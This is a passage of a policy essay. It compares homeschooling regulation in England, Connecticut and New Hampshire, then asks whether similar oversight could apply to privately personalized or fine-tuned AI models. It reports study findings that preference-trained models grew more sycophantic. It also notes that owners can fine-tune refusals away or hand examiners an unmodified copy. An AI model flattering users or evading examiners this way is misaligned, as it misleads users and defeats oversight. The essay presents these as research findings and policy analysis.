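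- such an investigation found significant harm or a likelihood of it, and the authority is acting to protect the child or has done so within the past five years.

The authority must refuse consent if it considers that attending school would be in the child's best interests, or that the parents have not made suitable arrangements to teach her. Otherwise it must consent. Parents may appeal to the education secretary against a refusal, and a parent who opposes the other's application may appeal if it succeeds. After a refusal, the authority need not consider a new application for six months. If a child is already learning at home and the concern is about harm, the authority will be able to order her to attend school.

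The department's main reason is that authorities already have a duty to find children who are not receiving a suitable education, but cannot find them without knowing which children are taught at home. It also cites children's safety. In May 2024, a national panel on child safeguarding reviewed 27 serious incidents involving 41 school-age children, of whom 29 appear to have been home-educated. Local children's services had known about only 17 of the 41. The department also cites Sara Sharif, whose father and stepmother took her out of school in April 2023, supposedly to educate her at home, and murdered her that August.

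Like other collections of tragic cases, these don't show how common harm is, but they do show that children's services can lose sight of a child. A register would help with that, but only up to a point. The Welsh Government's *Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026 and elective home education* describes two home-educated children in Wales who died. Council staff knew about both, but nobody had been able to insist on seeing them. The parent of one, a seven-year-old who died in 2024, had refused a meeting and sent written evidence of the children's education instead.

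Parliament tried to deal with this problem too. Authorities will have to consider the home and any other place where a child learns, both when they first register her and when they decide whether to order her to attend school. The government must also try out compulsory meetings in up to 30 percent of English authorities for two to five years. Parents in those areas who want to withdraw a child from school will have to discuss their plans with the authority, normally with the child present.

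On learning, the department says that most parents who home educate do so in their children's best interests, but that a growing number of parents of children with complex needs are doing so unprepared. In autumn 2025, authorities counted 34,700 children missing education, including about 3,100 (9 percent) whose home education was unsuitable. That is roughly one for every forty children officially counted as home-educated. The figure is incomplete because authorities can judge only the families they know about.

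The consent rule for special schools is the hardest part of the Act to defend. It applies to parents nobody suspects of anything, and the department itself cites inspectors' findings that children with special needs leave school because schools are not meeting those needs. An authority that chose the school will decide whether the child may leave, using a "best interests" standard that Reich thinks depends on a view of the good life. The better argument for the rule is that some of these children need specialist teaching or therapy that few parents can provide. Both considerations would be easier to weigh if someone other than the authority made the first decision. Some Welsh home education groups object to oversight more generally and advise parents not to meet their council.

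Almost none of this applies yet. The Department for Education (2026) told local authorities the day after the Act passed that the home education measures were not in force and that it would first consult on guidance and regulations. The section on consent took effect immediately, but only for specified purposes, and on 1 September 2026 the official text of the Act still included provisions not yet in force. Ministers have not yet decided details such as how many hours a tutor can teach a child before having to report it. The registers and the consent rule for children at risk will extend to Wales, which already requires consent for children in special schools, but the Welsh Government left the timing to its successor.

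The Act does not require a test or specify what parents must teach. The department says parents may keep using the content and methods they prefer as long as the education is suitable and, where relevant, in the child's best interests.

### Connecticut

Connecticut Governor Ned Lamont signed Public Act 26-37 in May 2026, after the rescue of the Waterbury man and the Child Advocate's study of children whose parents had withdrawn them from school. Starting in the 2027–28 school year, the law, *An Act Concerning the Provision of Parent-Managed Learning* (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026), will require parents who want to take a child out of public school to teach her at home to sign a form in person at the school district's office. The district then has two business days to ask DCF, the state's child protection agency, to check its records on every adult who lives with the child.

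If any of those adults is on the state's child abuse and neglect registry or is under DCF investigation for abuse or neglect, the parents may not withdraw the child. The district must tell the parents why, and how to challenge the finding. This check is narrower than a search for any past report, which would have flagged far more of the families in the Child Advocate's sample.

English authorities will have to consider what is best for the particular child, but a Connecticut superintendent will have no such discretion. A new investigation based on a neighbor's malicious report will block a withdrawal, just as a confirmed case of violence will. The block should be temporary if the Department of Children and Families finds nothing, but a child bullied by classmates would have to stay at the school in the meantime.

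The check is also easy to avoid, because it applies only when a child moves directly from public school to home. Parents who transfer her to a private school need only show that she will attend it, and if they later withdraw her to teach her at home, they need only complete an updated form. Families whose children never enrolled in public school face no check.

Starting in 2028–29, parents must also state each year whether their child will attend a public school, attend a private school or learn at home. The Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's official summary, *An Act Concerning the Provision of Parent-Managed Learning* (2026), notes that this requirement effectively exempts most children whose parents were already teaching them at home. A child who is eight in 2028 and has never been to school could remain exempt until she turns 18 in 2038, unless her family moves to another district.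 If a form does not arrive by November 1, the school board must try at least three times to contact the parents, and must notify the state education department if it cannot reach them by that same date, which evidently leaves no time to make the calls.

Even an incomplete list will give researchers some of the figures they have lacked, since school boards will report how many children are learning at home. But the state will not learn what those children know, because the act does not require a test, a portfolio or an evaluation. Parents must still teach reading, writing, arithmetic, US history, citizenship and a few other subjects, but the act removes the requirement that parents who keep a child out of public school be able to show that the child is receiving equivalent instruction elsewhere.

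HSLDA says the law treats every homeschooling family as a suspect. It has complained to the US Department of Education that the records check violates the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA), a federal law that limits when schools can share pupils' records without parental consent. Connecticut's legislators tried to avoid this problem by declaring DCF a "state educational authority" for the check. HSLDA replies that looking for child abusers is not an educational function, and that the exception Congress made for child welfare agencies is much narrower. The objection is serious because a state cannot escape a federal law just by relabeling an agency. If HSLDA wins, Connecticut may have to run the check another way or drop it.

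The act does not support HSLDA's further claim that a family with someone on the registry is permanently barred from homeschooling, even if that person later gets the listing overturned. The act blocks a withdrawal if an adult in the home is on the registry when the district checks, so parents could apply again once the name came off.

### New Hampshire

Less than two months after Connecticut passed its law, New Hampshire loosened its homeschooling rules. Since 1990 it had required parents to notify officials when they began homeschooling, keep records of their child's work and have the child evaluated every year. NHPR's *Ayotte signs bill loosening homeschooling requirements* (2026) reports that Governor Kelly Ayotte signed House Bill 1268 in July 2026, making all of this optional for most families. The House approved the final version by 178 votes to 170, according to the New Hampshire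 General Court's official record of the bill, *HB1268* (2026).

The New Hampshire General Court's *Home Education*, the statute now in force, still requires notice from some parents. They must submit a declaration when they withdraw a child from public school or want the child to use its classes or activities. The declaration contains only the child's name, date of birth and address, and a parent's signature. Parents whose child has never attended public school and does not use its programs do not have to notify anyone. Officials may not adopt any other policy on homeschooled children, and the state generally may not track them in its education database.

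The statute calls parents' right to direct their child's education "a natural right". Germany's constitution also calls raising children the natural right of parents, but adds that it is their duty and that the state supervises how they perform it. The two governments start from the same principle, yet Germany bans homeschooling and the other barely regulates it. They differ on whether the state has a role of its own in education.

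According to DeWitt's *Bill advances to ease regulations on New Hampshire home education* (2026), the bill's sponsor, Representative Kristin Noble, wanted the law to assume that parents do the right thing by their children. In the Concord Monitor's *Proposed legislation would eliminate nearly all home education requirements* (2026), longtime home educator Doris Hohensee said that the bill would make parents "assumed innocent for the first time" and argued that families cooperate more readily with public schools when they do not fear them. This presumption in favor of parents is Glanzer's view of the burden of proof, and New Hampshire has adopted it almost in full. Like Glanzer, the state treats public money differently, with separate rules for families who pay for home teaching with a state-funded education account.

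Democrats objected that the bill would lower standards. Representative Muriel Hall asked what would happen if parents kept their children home and taught them nothing. Noble answered that parents would still have to educate their children, but that officials could no longer treat homeschooling itself as neglect.

The statute only partly answers Hall's question. In child protection cases, the state must presume that a home education program meets the legal requirement, and it may not count a lack of notice, records or assessments against the parents. A presumption leaves room for other evidence, so a social worker who found that a ten-year-old could not read might still be able to act. But the law has removed the evaluation that would most easily have produced such evidence.

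Legislators left out some proposals that went further. An early version of the bill would have exempted homeschooled children from limits on their working hours, and Representative Loren Selig objected that this would take away their protection under child labor law. The New Hampshire General Court's *HB 1268* (2026), the version the House passed in March, dropped the exemption but would have barred child welfare workers from entering a homeschooling family's house without a warrant or a genuine emergency. It would also have required anyone who reported a family mainly because it homeschooled to pay at least $1,000 in damages. Neither clause is in the home education statute now in force.

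Some homeschoolers also had doubts. The Concord Monitor reported that Amanda Weeden, a founding member of Granite State Home Educators (GSHE), wrote on social media that removing notice would be "a disaster" unless parents had some legally recognized way to prove that they were homeschooling. In the later *NH Home Ed Law Rewritten*, GSHE welcomes the end of routine paperwork but warns that the new law gives families no strong defense if a school accuses them of truancy. In *Home Education Documentation Recommendations*, it advises parents to keep records anyway and to have a notary witness a signed statement that they are homeschooling. GSHE had asked legislators to make officials accept such a statement as a defense, but the legislators did not.

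Notice requirements can protect parents as well as burden them. A mother who has registered her daughter can show a suspicious official that she is homeschooling lawfully. A New Hampshire mother who has never dealt with a public school now has to produce her own proof, and cannot be sure anyone will accept it.

The state has also given up information about who is homeschooled. Parents had been starting about 3,000 home education programs a year, although officials never knew how many were active because few families reported when they stopped. The state will now learn only about children who leave public school or use its programs.

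### Safety, learning and shared values

Most of the reasons governments give for regulating homeschooling concern children's safety, their learning, or citizens' shared values. The table compares what each law can do for a homeschooled child or, in Germany, for a child who must attend school instead.

| | Safety | Learning | Shared values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Teachers see the child regularly | Teachers teach and assess her | She meets children from other backgrounds |
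| Netherlands (as of 2010) | No check after an exemption | No check after an exemption | None for exempted children, though nearly all others attend school |
| England (once in force) | Register, consent for children at risk, attention to the home | Authorities can demand evidence of a suitable education | None |
| Connecticut (from 2027–28) | Records check on leaving public school for home | Required subjects, but no assessment | Citizenship is a required subject, but nobody checks |
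| New Hampshire | A declaration on leaving public school | None | None |

All three reasons can support Germany's law, but only shared values could justify a ban, because inspectors could check on children's safety at home and tests could show whether they were learning. The German courts acknowledged that the quality of home teaching was not the issue, so a homeschooling family cannot win in Germany with excellent test results. It would have to persuade the courts that its children meet enough people who think differently, and in *Konrad* the courts doubted that any home could provide this as well as a school.

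England and Connecticut justify their laws mainly by child safety, and neither tries to make parents teach a particular outlook. This makes the laws easier for a liberal state to defend, because parents of every religion agree that nobody should beat a child. But the laws also have to help officials find the children in danger, and England's is better designed for this. Its register will cover children who have never been to school, and officials will have more ways to find out how a child is living. Connecticut's check will identify some dangerous adults when they try to withdraw a child from school, but it will miss those who plan ahead.

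New Hampshire's law serves none of the three reasons directly. Its purpose is to protect parents' freedom, which is a legitimate aim. If Hohensee is right, some children will also benefit because their parents become more willing to use public school classes, but that would be hard to confirm because the state no longer collects the information.

Of the reasons for regulating homeschooling, these governments serve learning least well, although it is the one on which Glanzer, Gilles and Reich come closest to agreeing. None of the five laws requires anyone outside the family to test whether a homeschooled ten-year-old can read. England comes closest, because an authority can demand evidence that the child's education is suitable, but a well-written report from her parents might satisfy it. New Hampshire abolished its yearly evaluation requirement when it could have replaced it with a short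 reading test.

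## How far can one person set the values of an AI model?

A large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, first learns to predict text by training on a huge amount of writing. Its developer then trains it further to answer in ways people approve of. Here, a model's "values" are what the trained model tends to recommend, refuse to do, and treat as true.

A small group of people often sets an AI model's tendencies. Developers pay workers to compare answers, and training makes the preferred kind of answer more likely. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023), in *Personalisation within bounds*, found that early projects typically relied on fewer than 100 workers, mostly in the United States. In one project, five contractors supplied half the data.

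Personalization means adapting a model's answers to one user's preferences or values. Much of it has little to do with values, as when a user wants answers in bullet points. But a user who wants advice that follows Catholic teaching is choosing the model's values, as a homeschooling parent chooses what to teach.

### Three ways to personalize a model

The easiest way for one person to influence a model's values is to tell it what they want. In the settings of a company's chatbot, a user might write that he is an Orthodox Jew and wants advice to take Jewish law into account. Many products also keep notes from earlier conversations. When he sends a new question, the product puts his instructions and any relevant notes in front of it, and the model answers using all this text. Its parameters, the numbers adjusted in training that determine its answers, stay the same, so deleting the text undoes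 the change.

The company can still limit the result, because it runs the model and processes the text. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), an essay on the company's rules for its models, describes monitoring and policy enforcement as parts of the product alongside custom instructions and memory. The user can read his own instructions but may not know which saved notes shaped a particular answer. Outsiders cannot see his conversations, though a researcher could enter the same instructions in another account and compare the answers.

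A company can also train a model on one user's preferences, which it usually learns from the user's ratings of different answers. *A Survey on Personalized Alignment* (Guan, Wu et al., 2025) describes a simple version of the mathematics. The system gives the user a number for each trait an answer can have, from −1 if she dislikes the trait to 1 if she likes it. To predict how much she will like an answer, the system multiplies each number by the answer's rating for that trait and adds the results.

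Suppose a user's preferences have a weight of 1 for formality and −0.5 for length. A formal, short answer rated 0.8 for formality and 0.2 for length scores 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7, while a casual, long answer rated 0.1 and 0.9 scores 0.1 − 0.45 = −0.35. Training would then make formal, short answers more likely for her.

Many systems instead learn a string of numbers that doesn't correspond to any trait people can name. The company still runs the model, so it can test the answers and block some of them. But neither its staff nor the user can find out what she wants by reading a sentence she wrote, as they could before.

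The third way is to fine-tune a model without the company's involvement. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, on chosen data, to change how it behaves. Anyone with the skill and equipment can do this privately to an open-weight model, one whose developer has published its trained parameters, as Meta has with Llama. A pastor could download such a model, fine-tune it on his church's sermons and run it on his own computer.

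Private fine-tuning can weaken values that the original developer trained into a model. The developer chose what to teach the model before release, but it cannot see what people do with their copies or take them back. No provider handles the pastor's conversations either. Other people will learn what his model is like only if he shares it or shows them its answers. Unless the law puts duties on people who modify models, nobody else has to approve the result.

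### Personalization within bounds

In 2023, soon after ChatGPT appeared, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues expected that companies would soon offer every user a different model. They proposed three tiers of rules to govern this:

1. The company that supplies the model must block answers that are very likely to be illegal, such as terrorist content or threats of violence.
2. That company, or another one that builds an application with the model, may add its own restrictions and requirements. It could require the model to give several viewpoints on whether cannabis should be legal, for example.
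3. Users choose whatever they like within the limits set by the first two tiers.

A user can never override a higher tier. Under these rules, a user could make a model rude or sarcastic, but a company could refuse to let him make it racist. Kirk and colleagues suggest that models might express different political opinions as long as those opinions stay within liberal democratic values, which would exclude fascism.

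That suggestion gives companies a good deal of political power. If the law does not specify which opinions count as liberal and democratic, an unelected company decides, and its choice applies to every application that uses its model. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that the framework does not say which principles should determine what belongs in each tier.

They also acknowledge that the framework depends on companies acting in good faith or regulators being able to control them. Meta had just released its first LLaMA model, and people with enough skill and computing power could already build their own systems from it. The user's tier may be the only one that still works on a private copy.

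### The argument against averaging

In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) goes further than permitting personalization and objects to training a model on everyone's combined preferences, because the average user may not exist. If one person scores 1 for formality and another scores −1, their average is 0. A model trained on that average would treat formality as unimportant, although both people care about it a lot.

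Majorities cause a similar problem. In Gârbacea's example, 60 percent of the people rating answers prefer direct ones and 40 percent want careful qualifications, so training produces a direct model that doesn't suit the 40 percent. The problem gets worse with more traits. If opinion divided 60 to 40 on each of three unrelated traits, only about 22 percent of people (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6) would be in the majority on all three.

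Gârbacea also appeals to the economist Kenneth Arrow's 1950 proof that no method of combining people's rankings of three or more options can meet a short list of reasonable conditions in every case. Gârbacea concedes that the theorem does not strictly apply to the way developers train models, but uses it to support the looser point that every way of combining preferences involves a choice about whose preferences count. That point is convincing, but imposing a value on a minority can be a good choice, as when a developer trains every model to discourage violence even though a few people would like models to encourage it.

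One objection is that people could no longer audit AI models or hold anyone accountable for them if every user had a different one. Gârbacea replies that models can differ and still meet a shared standard, a minimum that applies to all of them. The proposed limits sort a model's behavior into three groups:

| What users may change | Examples |
|---|---|
| Freely | Tone, length, format, how technical an answer is |
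| With safeguards | Value-laden or sensitive topics, conversations with vulnerable people |
| Never | Factual accuracy, safety-critical information, content that harms others |

The principle behind the table is that users may change behavior that mainly affects themselves, while behavior that affects other people must stay the same for everyone. This works well for tone and threats. It is harder to apply to factual accuracy, because a man whose model agrees that the earth is 6,000 years old is mostly misinforming himself. A rule against such a model would have to be justified by his own interest in the truth or by the public's interest in some shared knowledge.

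Religion, politics and morality fall into the middle group, where Gârbacea would allow personalization if users can see and correct what the system has learned about them. The system would also have to avoid reinforcing biased or harmful patterns and keep exposing users to other viewpoints. A model that always agrees with its user may remove the disagreement that leads people to reconsider their beliefs. This is a real drawback, but an adult who has asked for a model that shares her faith may reasonably say she can find disagreement elsewhere.

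Leaving everyone with the same model also has a drawback. Gârbacea cites a 2026 study by Abdulhai and colleagues in which heavy use of language models led to a nearly 70 percent increase in essays that stayed neutral on a contested question. If a shared model makes people's opinions blander, developers cannot assume it is the safe choice.

### What OpenAI lets users change

OpenAI publishes its rules for its models in the Model Spec. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced the current version on 29 October 2026. This version is built around five values, including faithfulness to what people intend and minimizing harm. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI sets the boundaries, outside developers direct their own applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set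 by OpenAI and the developers.

In its March essay, OpenAI explained that the rules differ in how easily a user can change them:

- Hard rules: no user or outside developer can override these. A user who asks for help making a bomb should not get it, whatever instructions he has written.
- Defaults that change only on request: these include truthfulness and objectivity. A user who wants the model to take a different factual stance has to say so explicitly.
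- Defaults that can change without a request: these include tone and style, which the model may adjust because of how the user writes.

OpenAI includes the middle group so that a model's account of the facts doesn't change in response to a user's apparent mood or opinions. A user who has to ask for the change at least knows he made it.

The October revision kept these levels. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the order of authority fundamentally unchanged, with users still able to explicitly override the middle group. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), an article on a German AI site, reports that OpenAI deleted most of its detailed style rules so that style could follow users' preferences more closely. OpenAI also added guidance on memory. As Mowshowitz describes it, the model should use what it knows about a user without reading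 too much into it, and should not let old information override the details of a new request.

OpenAI therefore treats factual accuracy as a default that users can give up, while Gârbacea wants it to stay the same whatever the user prefers. OpenAI's rule seems better for a novelist who needs a convincing flat-earth character, or a believer who wants a question answered from within her religion. It is riskier for someone who asks once for a false picture of the world and relies on it for years, especially if the product saves the request and he forgets making it.

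OpenAI has also limited its own power over what users hear. It promises never to use hidden instructions in its own products, such as ChatGPT, to deliberately make the model less objective. Users have to take much of this on trust. OpenAI says its models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec, partly because training can have unintended effects. The rules cover OpenAI's models in ChatGPT and in its paid service for developers, so they don't apply to a Llama model in a pastor's study.

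### PRISM-X

Published rules describe what users may change, but it takes experiments to find out whether people prefer a model fitted to them. Researchers have often tested personalization on AI models that play the part of users, but *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Leqi and colleagues, 2026) tested it on real people. In an earlier project, PRISM, 1,500 people from 75 countries talked to language models in 2023 and rated the answers. *PRISM-X* brought back 530 of them, from 52 countries, in 2025 for a session that took 52 minutes on average.

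Each participant talked to four models side by side without knowing which was which. All but some of the prompted models used the same small, open-weight Llama model:

- The unmodified model had only the general training that Meta had given it.
- The prompted model received a written description of the participant. Some participants had a larger Llama model for this condition.
- The pooled model had further training on the ratings of all the PRISM participants together.
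- The individual model had training on the same ratings, plus an adjustment for each participant.

The adjustment was a short string of numbers that the system added to the participant's messages. The system computed it as *V* × *w*, where *V* is a set of patterns shared by all participants and *w* gives each pattern's weight for one person. Even the individual model therefore described each person as a mixture of patterns found in the whole group.

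Participants held four conversations with each model: one about anything they liked, one about their values, one about a controversial subject and one about their emotional wellbeing. They picked the best of the four opening answers. After the full conversation, they rated each model from 0 to 100 and said how much they would pay for it.

| Model | Chosen for best opening answer | Rating, compared with unmodified model | Weekly price, compared with unmodified model |
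|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | 31.8% | +5.8 points | +$0.43 |
| Pooled | 28.5% | +4.3 points | +$0.33 |
| Unmodified | 22.0% | – | – |
| Prompted | 17.7% | −3.6 points | −$0.22 |

Participants rated the individual model highest, but only about a quarter of its advantage came from fitting it to each person. The rest came from training on everyone's ratings. When participants ranked the models after the full conversations, the difference between the individual and pooled models was too small to distinguish from chance. This is a problem for Gârbacea's argument, because averaging over a very diverse group produced a model that most people in the group liked nearly as much as their own.

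The experiment does not refute the argument, however. The original participants gave only about 46 ratings each, which is little for a system to learn from, and many of those ratings probably concerned style more than conviction. The experiment also measured how much people liked the answers, not how far a model's values had moved toward theirs. Someone trying to change those values with carefully chosen data could probably go much further.

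The prompted model's poor result does not show that instructions and memory work poorly in commercial products. Kirk and colleagues used small models and simple prompts, and they expect prompting to work better with leading models. The prompted model also gave the shortest answers, and participants tended to prefer longer ones. After the researchers adjusted for length, its disadvantage in the rankings largely disappeared, and the individual model's lead over the unmodified one shrank but remained.

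Training on ratings also changed how the models treated people. Another AI model scored the answers from 1 to 10, and the pooled and individual models both scored higher than the other two for sycophancy, meaning flattery and excessive agreement (by 0.50 points), and for behaving like a friend instead of a tool (by 0.63). Participants gave higher ratings to answers with more of both traits. Sycophancy also built up during conversations, since a more sycophantic answer tended to make the user's next message more flattering, and a more flattering message tended to make the next answer more sycophantic. Someone who trains a model by rewarding the answers they like may therefore get one that agrees with them more than they intended, whatever their values.

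Participants found it more acceptable for a system to use preferences people state or ratings they give (an average of 74 on a 100-point scale) than to infer preferences from sources such as chat history or psychological traits (52.5). Memory features mostly rely on inference. Participants found chat history useful for personalization but thought it gave them less control.

### Five days of personalized advice

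A single session cannot show whether people grow attached to a personalized model. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, a study from Google DeepMind, followed 992 people who talked to a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The subject was always relationships, such as how to set boundaries or repair a friendship. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three conditions:

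- No personalization: the chatbot knew nothing about the person and forgot each conversation.
- Memory: it received a summary of the person's earlier conversations.
- Survey: it received a profile based on a long questionnaire that the person had filled in beforehand.

Participants rated the memory and survey chatbots as much more personalized, but did not feel closer to them. Over the five days of daily chats, closeness and the belief that the chatbot was competent and useful grew at about the same rate in all three groups. People in the personalized groups were no more likely to regret what they had shared, or to accept impossible suggestions from the AI in a test of over-reliance.

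Personalization did have some effects on advice and disclosure. After the first conversation, people in both personalized groups were less willing to take the chatbot's advice than the unpersonalized group. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot may feel intrusive if it seems to know you too soon, but this can't be the whole explanation, because the memory chatbot had nothing to remember on the first day. They note that it already had different instructions, which may have changed how it gave advice. The gap narrowed later in the week for the survey group.

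People in the memory group shared more personal details in their messages over time, although they did not report more intimate conversations than anyone else. By the end, people in the unpersonalized and memory groups felt less comfortable asking other humans for advice. The survey group showed no such decline with friends and experts. The researchers wonder whether a chatbot that works from a questionnaire seems more like a machine, and so less like a substitute for a friend. Many of these effects were small, and several came from analyses the researchers had not planned, so the findings might not replicate.

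A five-day study with these questions may have missed something about attachment. Akbulut and colleagues report that in an earlier trial from 2025, also led by Kirk, chatbots with a memory did not improve people's social or emotional health but made them more likely to see the AI as a friend and to think that AI can be conscious.

Neither PRISM-X nor the five-day study tested whether a personalized model changes anyone's moral, religious or political beliefs. Research on persuasion comes closer, but its results are mixed. Akbulut and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues in which tailoring political arguments to a person's background or opinions made them only slightly more persuasive. The model's size, training and style of argument mattered more. In a 2024 study by Matz and colleagues, however, messages that ChatGPT had matched to people's personalities or politics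 were significantly more persuasive than generic ones.

Those experiments concern a model that tries to change a person's mind. Someone who gives a model his own values is more likely to want it to agree with him, so researchers would need to look at whether he stops changing his mind. That effect would take months or years to appear and would be hard to observe in people who run their models privately.

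## Do the arguments for overseeing homeschooling apply to private AI models?

A homeschooling parent can shape a child's values at home, out of public view, and someone who fine-tunes an open-weight model on his own computer can shape the model's values just as privately. A pastor who trains a model on his church's sermons, for example, chooses the values, supplies the training text and decides when the model's answers are good enough.

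Writers on AI have compared training with upbringing. In *Theories of Parenting and their Application to Artificial Intelligence*, Croeser and Eckersley (2019) point out that parents and AI researchers both create new agents, which often act in unintended ways and eventually affect other people. They complain that AI researchers borrow ideas about child development but usually ignore what parents do. *From Model Training to Model Raising* (2025) proposes bringing up a model "much like a child". Developers would present the training material in a deliberate order, as if it were the model's own experience. The aim is to make values part of everything the model learns, so that it could not function without them.

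Both papers are about how to raise a model well, while the homeschooling debate is largely about who may check on parents. Reich, Glanzer and Kunzman made their arguments about children, and they might not accept the results of extending those arguments to private models.

The biggest difference is that a child is a person whose future a bad upbringing could harm, whereas a model, as far as anyone knows, has no such future.

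### Whose interests are at stake?

Bartholet (2020), in *Homeschooling Rights*, calls homeschooling "a realm of near-absolute parental power" and objects that parents can use it to deny a child a meaningful education or to hide abuse. Her argument applies only when someone is subject to that power. When an adult trains a model to agree with his church and only he talks to it, he is not under anyone else's power, and he can delete the model whenever he wants. Feinberg's rights-in-trust do not justify oversight here either, because an adult can already use the freedoms they protect.

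He may still do himself some harm if the model never gives him cause to revise his beliefs, a danger Gârbacea calls "value lock-in". This resembles Reich's concern about children who cannot examine what their parents taught them. But a liberal state lets adults enter monasteries, read one newspaper for fifty years and drop friends who argue with them. It would need a special reason to stop them from using a model that never challenges their beliefs.

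If the pastor puts his model on a tablet for the Sunday school, the child protection argument applies, even though the same model harmed nobody in his study. An eight-year-old who asks it questions has the same interests as any other pupil. She did not choose the model's values and may not realize that somebody chose them.

A private model can also affect people who never use it. Kirk and colleagues describe a user who adapts a model to write misogynistic comments in bulk and post them online, or to argue against women's rights on his behalf. A landlord might train a model on his past decisions and use it to sort tenants' applications, and the model could then reproduce his dislike of foreign names. The applicants deserve the same protection as they would if he sorted the applications by hand. The law can usually forbid the discrimination without anyone having to examine the model's values.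 Inspecting the model beforehand makes more sense when the potential harm is too serious to wait for, as with instructions for a bomb.

### When many models agree with their users

The civic argument applies better to private models because it does not depend on a vulnerable pupil. Reich thought that customized education would leave citizens with too little in common. Kirk and colleagues similarly argue that a model that mirrors a user's biases harms other people too, because a society of such users polarizes more easily. Gârbacea adds that personalized models could go further than social media feeds, since they interpret information as well as select it. Two neighbors might ask about the same court ruling and receive summaries that leave out different facts.

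Private models could also become much more common than homeschooling. Homeschooling often takes up a parent's working day, while typing an instruction to a chatbot takes a minute. ChatGPT had more than 100 million users within two months of its launch. A civic harm that is hard to detect when 3.4 percent of children are homeschooled could be serious if most adults had a model that agreed with them.

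This is still a prediction. Kirk and colleagues relied heavily on research into social media and search engines, and the experiments with personalized chatbots did not test the prediction. An adult who uses a religious chatbot also has colleagues, relatives and a television, whereas a homeschooled eight-year-old may meet only the people her parents choose.

If the harm is real, most of it will probably come from ordinary commercial products. Few people have the skill to fine-tune a model at home, but anyone can tell a company's chatbot what they believe. A government worried about polarization would therefore achieve little by regulating hobbyists, and it can already identify and regulate the companies.

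### Values imposed by a state or a company

Glanzer argues that Reich underestimates how readily states use regulation to weaken civil society. The Supreme Court had a similar concern in the 1920s. Kunzman recalls that in *Pierce* the Court denied that a state may "standardize its children", and that in *Meyer* it warned against ancient plans to take children from their parents to "submerge the individual and develop ideal citizens".

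China now applies such a policy to AI. *Positive Alignment* (2026) reports that Chinese law requires generative AI to follow core socialist values, which the Communist Party sets. A citizen who wants advice from a Buddhist or a liberal point of view has good reason to want a private copy of a model that officials do not control. The paper contrasts this policy with an approach based on the work of Cass Sunstein, the legal scholar whom Reich cites. In that approach, AI helps people overcome biases and gaps in their information but lets them decide what a good life is.

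A company can also impose its values. *Positive Alignment* describes a "values chokepoint", where the institution that trains a model builds in one set of values before anyone else can adapt it. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Santurkar and colleagues, which found that training on human feedback moved models toward the opinions of liberal, richer and better educated people, and away from those of older and religious people. An elderly Baptist may be right to feel that a chatbot was not made for people like him. His reason for adapting a model is similar to that of parents who take their children out of public school because the textbooks ignore religion.

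The argument against imposed values is stronger for a person using their own AI model than for a parent teaching a child. A state that overrides parents can point to the child's interests, but someone who asks their own computer about God is doing something much like reading in private. The argument still has the same limit as in *Pierce*, where the Court left the state free to inspect schools. It does not rule out a ban on models explaining how to make a nerve agent, because such a ban does not favor any religion.

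### What an examiner could find out

Models are far easier to test than children. Kunzman's basic skills test might take an hour every year or two, but a ten-year-old gets tired and may remember questions from the last test. An examiner could ask a model 10,000 questions overnight, each in twenty different wordings, starting a new session every time so that no answer influenced the next.

The examiner can also copy a model exactly, so a second laboratory could repeat the tests, or compare the model with the version its owner started from to see what the owner's training changed. Researchers cannot compare a child taught at home with the same child taught at school, which is a large part of why research on homeschooling is so inconclusive.

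Exact copying also makes cheating easy. The owner of a private model could submit the original version instead of the one he modified, whereas a mother would struggle to send someone else's daughter to a reading test in place of her own. Even if the owner submits the right version, the examiner might miss instructions that he adds when he uses it at home.

Officials can oversee a private AI model only if they know it exists. A homeschooled child usually has a birth certificate and a doctor, and neighbors may see her outside during school hours. When she grows up, she can tell people how her parents raised her. A model on a private disk leaves no such traces. To find unreported models, officials would have to search people's computers, which is at least as intrusive as the home inspections that Fineman and Shepherd thought the public would never accept. Checking a model is much more practical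 once its owner publishes or sells it, because other people can then see it.

### Two rules, tested for clarity and capacity

Kunzman's two tests for legal rights are whether it is clear what an interest involves and whether the state can secure it. These tests can also help to judge rules for private AI models.

A ban on help with serious crime can be very clear if it names the crimes, and an examiner can then check a model against it. According to ECIJA's *The European Parliament and the Council approve the Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), a European Union regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026 bans the use of AI to generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban applies from 2 December 2026. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains that the intimate images must be realistic,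 and that consent must be explicit, informed and freely given. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that the ban also covers systems not designed for these purposes.

A general ban on "helping with crime" would be much less clear, because a chemistry student and a bomber may ask the same question. Lawmakers would have to list specific kinds of help, and would still argue about borderline cases.

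The state can enforce a specific ban against companies, which can block requests on the models they run. It has much less control over a private copy, since the owner can train the model until it no longer refuses. Often the state can only punish the owner afterward. But Kunzman accepts that children have a legal right not to suffer physical abuse at home, even though officials discover some abuse late or never. He accepts this right because people largely agree on what abuse is and can judge a case objectively. A ban on models that produce child abuse images meets the same standard.

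A duty to present opposing views applies much less well to private models. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* describes several meanings that Sorensen and colleagues gave to pluralism in 2024. Under "Overton pluralism", a model presents a range of reasonable answers to a question. Under "steerable pluralism", a user can steer it toward one perspective. The pastor's model is a product of steerable pluralism and would violate a duty based on Overton pluralism.

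Even if lawmakers chose Overton pluralism, someone would still have to decide which answers are reasonable. If asked whether a Christian may join the army, a model could give the pacifist's answer, the just-war theorist's, and perhaps the atheist's objection to the question. An examiner could count the answers but would struggle to judge whether the model presented them fairly. A model could explain atheism only to refute it, as the Oregon mother Cynthia Carroll did with evolution.

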